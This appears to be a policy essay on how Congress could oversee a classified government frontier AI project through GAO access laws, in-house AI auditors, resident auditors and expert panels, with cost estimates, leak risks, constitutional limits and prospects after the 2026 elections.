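GAO would probably get neither the test results nor the access list from the CIA. The DNI's directive, ICD 114, generally keeps "analytical techniques" from auditors, and the CIA could put the test results in that category. The access list looks more like ordinary security management, but the CIA could still refuse to hand it over. The CIA would have to give GAO a written reason, and GAO could not sue for foreign intelligence records.

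A president who wanted to keep GAO out could therefore give the project to an intelligence agency. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the audit apply to the project no matter which agency ran it.

### Five ways to build the support

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls secret government AI a "double black box" because the government hides the program from outsiders and even the model's developers may be unable to explain its answers. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025), Patel (2025) found this central argument well supported. But Patel questioned whether members of Congress and their staff had the expertise to evaluate the information Deeks wants them to receive, so Congress needs people who can use the information as well as access to it.

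The table compares five designs.

| Design | Legal right | Clearance | Skill | If the agency refuses | Independence | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law restating GAO's access | Broad, but the DNI can withhold some information | Existing GAO staff | Unchanged | DNI explains to committees; no new right to sue | Depends on the Comptroller General | Low |
| AI unit inside GAO | GAO's current rights | Long wait for new recruits | High, if GAO can hire | GAO's current remedies | Depends on the Comptroller General | Moderate, if staff see several projects |
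| Division of a new technology office | Whatever Congress grants | Long wait for new recruits | High | Mostly pressure from committees | High, with a balanced board | Moderate |
| Panel of outside experts | Depends on the committee it serves | Quick for members already cleared | Very high, but part-time | Committee subpoena | Weak, if members work in the industry | Moderate |
| Resident auditors | Strong, for one project | A few people | Depends on whom GAO sends | Project can lose money | Good, if GAO rotates them | Few people, but deep access |

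A law restating GAO's access would help most at the intelligence agencies. Under *HR 2701*, the 2010 House bill, the DNI could have withheld information to protect "vital national security interests," but not solely because it was highly classified or in a separate compartment. The DNI would have had seven days to explain a refusal to the committees with jurisdiction, and the Comptroller General could have sent them comments. But the GAO section created no right to sue, so the DNI could still have refused and accepted the criticism.

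McClanahan (2023), in *Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee*, urged Congress to pass the same provision again, calling it revenue neutral because it would not give GAO any more responsibilities. That is true of the law itself, but GAO would have to spend money on specialists and computing to use its new access to test a frontier model.

An AI unit inside GAO would supply the specialists. The Comptroller General could start a small one without a new law by moving people from GAO's technology and cybersecurity teams. The unit could work with auditors who already know how to get into special access programs. But if an intelligence agency withheld the test results, even excellent specialists could do little. The Comptroller General would also choose the unit's leader, so a new Comptroller General who disliked the unit's work could weaken it.

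A cleared division of a new technology office, such as the one proposed in H.R. 10946, would not depend on the Comptroller General. But an independent office can take years to earn trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) describes how the founding director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) resigned, the Republican vice chair of its board quit, and board members had their own aides working inside the office. OTA needed most of a decade to win both parties' confidence.

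Outside experts could start sooner, especially if they already had clearances. The Senate intelligence committee's Technical Advisory Group is a precedent within Congress. Deeks suggests an expert board, perhaps modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch that sees classified information. Patel considers this kind of oversight critical but thinks the privacy board would need a broader mission and far more resources. The board would also need protection from the president. In January 2025, President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

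Resident auditors would give Congress the best access to a single project. The law funding the project could require it to give GAO staff a permanent office, continuous access to its logs and test results, and the right to run their own tests. The law could also withhold part of the money if the project shut the auditors out. The Pentagon could then admit them without first consulting committee leaders. At an intelligence agency, a clear statute would override the DNI's directive.

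This has precedents too. GAO kept an auditor at the NSA for decades, though mostly to check vouchers. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, monitor work with nuclear explosives at the Energy Department's Pantex plant in Texas.

The safety board's experience also shows that an agency can limit overseers who are already on site. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order restricting the board's access to information. GAO found that some of the restrictions had no basis in law, according to HSToday's *DOE and Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Should Together Strengthen Oversight*, and the department replaced the order in June 2020. A law on resident auditors should therefore list the records and systems they can use, because they can do little on site without them.

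The most useful combination would be a unit of AI experts inside GAO and a funding law that put some of them on site, inside an intelligence agency if necessary. Outside experts could help while GAO recruited and cleared the unit's staff.

### What would a GAO unit cost?

Suppose, for illustration, that GAO hires 12 people who have trained or tested AI models, six computer security specialists, eight auditors, and a total of four lawyers, managers and security officers.

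| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30 people at $242,000 each | $7.3 million |
| Extra pay | $150,000 each for the 18 technical specialists | $2.7 million |
| Secure rooms | 6,000 square feet at $1,000 per square foot, spread over ten years | $0.6 million |
| Computing | 128 chips rented all year at $5 per hour each | $5.6 million |
| Total | | $16.2 million |

The staff figure is GAO's fiscal 2026 appropriation divided by its full-time positions, so it includes some overhead as well as pay. The other prices are assumptions. The total is about 2 percent of GAO's appropriation. The auditors would use the rented chips to prepare tests, then run the final tests on the project's own computers so that the weights never left the building.

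The extra $150,000 might not be enough. If a specialist could earn $800,000 a year in salary and stock at an AI company, and GAO paid $200,000, matching the company would take another $600,000 per person. For 18 specialists, that comes to $10.8 million instead of $2.7 million, which would raise the unit's total cost to $24.3 million. Congress could afford this, but it would probably have to change GAO's pay rules, since these specialists would earn more than three times as much as the Comptroller General. GAO could also offer two-year appointments to people willing to take a pay cut for that long.

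Time may be a bigger problem than money. If GAO needed six months to recruit specialists, a year to clear them and three months to get them into the project, they would start work 21 months after Congress approved the money. If one candidate in five failed the clearance process or gave up waiting, GAO would have to recruit about 23 specialists to end up with 18.

GAO could shorten the wait by starting with staff who already have clearances. The Pentagon also allows special access with an interim clearance in individual cases, but it's unclear from its rules whether GAO's recruits would qualify.

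### Would more auditors mean more leaks?

Giving more people access to the project increases the risk, but there would be only a few resident auditors. If 500 engineers and officials already had access, ten auditors would increase the number by 2 percent. The auditors would need to run the model but wouldn't need to copy it.

Congress drafted detailed safeguards for GAO audits of intelligence agencies in 2010. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2011* (2010) prints an amendment by Representative Anna Eshoo, a Democrat on the House intelligence committee. For audits involving intelligence sources and methods, the amendment would have required GAO to keep all its working papers in the audited agency's facilities and name its auditors in advance. Its staff would have faced the same penalties for a leak as the agency's employees. These rules would also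 work well for a secret AI project.

They would not remove the risk entirely. Someone who audited several secret projects might know more than most of their engineers, and so be a more valuable target for a foreign spy. GAO could reduce this risk by assigning different people to each project, but would then need a larger unit.

### Could the president refuse anyway?

The president could argue that the Constitution lets the executive branch decide who sees national security secrets. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that this power comes primarily from the president's role as commander in chief and exists whether or not Congress grants it. But the case was about one worker's clearance, and the Court said judges were reluctant to interfere "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise."

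Congress has its own constitutional powers, since it decides whether to fund the project and the Constitution requires a regular account of public spending. The president's argument is fairly strong for a covert operation or a message to a foreign leader, but much weaker for the test results of a computer system that Congress paid for, especially if only cleared auditors see them. Still, a court might take years to decide, and the president could sign the law while announcing that he would not follow its provisions on auditors.

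Congress could withhold part of the project's funds until the agency's head certified that the auditors had full access. Making the funds depend on GAO's certification would be legally riskier, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, may not carry out the law. For the same reason, the auditors should have no power to approve or stop a training run. GAO could still tell Congress if the agency's certification was false.

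### Don't the intelligence committees already do this?

Representative Mac Thornberry, a Republican who opposed Eshoo's amendment, argued that Congress should make its own intelligence committees more effective before bringing in others. The Obama White House wanted those committees to have exclusive jurisdiction over four areas, beginning with the evaluation and audit of intelligence activities. National Security Advisor James Jones listed the areas in a May 2010 letter, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

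Thornberry's concern was reasonable, because intelligence agencies could waste a lot of time answering the same questions from several committees. But Eshoo was on the House intelligence committee, and she complained that it could not send GAO into the agencies it oversaw, as other committees could. The committee's few dozen staff oversee the whole intelligence community, so they are unlikely to have time to test an AI model themselves.

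Eshoo's amendment also offered a reasonable compromise for other committees. If one of them requested an audit, the DNI could have removed any parts about covert action or sources and methods and given them only to the intelligence committees. Congress could use the same arrangement for a secret AI project, but it would need to define these terms narrowly so that the DNI couldn't treat everything the model did as an intelligence method.

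### Who would check the experts?

Auditors might still need the project's engineers to explain how the model works. The engineers could mislead them or miss the same problems the auditors do. Deeks expects government lawyers to struggle to trace the data used to train AI systems, particularly when a contractor does the training. The best protection is for auditors to choose their own tests and repeat some of the project's, though they will still need the engineers' help to set up the model.

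The independent specialists may have conflicts of interest too. Most people who can test frontier models have probably worked for one of the few companies that build them, and many will own shares in those companies or hope to return. GAO could make its specialists sell the shares, keep them off audits of former employers for two years, and bar them from joining a company they recently audited.

Under these rules, a small unit would quickly run short of eligible auditors. If four of GAO's 12 AI specialists had recently worked for the company that built the model, only eight could audit it. Strict rules on future jobs would also discourage applicants, so GAO might have to choose between a larger unit and stricter rules. An outside panel would have more conflicts of interest, because its members would usually keep their other jobs.

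### Would Congress use it?

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that OTA closed because too few members of Congress used it. The Republican push to cut spending in 1995 also contributed, but low demand left OTA with few defenders. GAO has a similar problem with intelligence, since the intelligence committees have rarely asked it to audit the CIA.

Members may be even less interested in auditing secret AI. Deeks notes that both parties see AI as essential to competing with China, which gives them little reason to slow a project down with questions. Members may also be unaware that anything has gone wrong. Deeks described current oversight by Congress and the courts as reactive in a March 2026 lecture reported by Carnegie Mellon University.

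Resident auditors would partly solve this problem because they would keep working and reporting even without new requests from committees, but someone in Congress would still have to read their reports. Deeks proposed a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff in *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay written before the book. Such a committee could regularly send the auditors questions and follow up on their findings.

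Deeks also wants a law requiring the executive branch to report high-risk uses of AI to Congress, much as it reports covert operations. Patel doubts that this approach fits AI well, because a covert operation is a distinct event while an AI system may run all day and make thousands of decisions. For a frontier project, Congress could require reports on events that are easier to identify, such as a large training run, a new kind of use or a serious incident. The auditors could then check these reports against the project's logs.

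### What the 2026 elections could change

Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Committees under the new majority will be able to subpoena records and compel people to testify, as NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) reported. They could do several other things without President Trump's signature:

- ask GAO to examine the government's secret uses of AI, with a full committee behind the request
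- let House members' personal aides get TS/SCI clearances, if the agencies that grant them cooperate
- revive a technical advisory group for one of the intelligence committees
- create a joint committee on AI by a resolution of both chambers

A bill to restate GAO's access, create a new technology office or require resident auditors would need the president's signature, as does GAO's annual funding. If he vetoed one of these bills, Congress could override the veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Democrats would almost certainly need Republican support to reach that.

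Congress could make the requirement harder to veto by putting it in a large defense or spending bill. But this did not work in 2010, when Democrats controlled Congress and the White House and still gave up their GAO provisions after a veto threat. Democrats next year will have more reason to want auditors inside the administration, since it is Republican, but Trump will also be more motivated to resist them.

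It is also unclear whether Congress will make secret AI a priority. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) sorts the investigations that lawmakers had promised by late November into ten topics. These include AI companies, Nvidia and chips, data centers, and surveillance, but none is specifically about classified AI projects. Incoming House Speaker Hakeem Jeffries has promised a "wide-ranging" investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

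The new Congress would have to act early. If it first funded a GAO unit in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027, and the unit took 21 months to get started, its specialists would begin work in July 2029, six months after that Congress had ended.

The Senate could get some results sooner through nominations. *Dem lawmakers vow inquest into CISA cuts, intel policy* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Democrats will control the confirmation hearings for the heads of the security agencies. If the DNI post became vacant, they could refuse to confirm a successor who would not promise GAO access to AI test results. The new DNI could then amend the directive without a new law.
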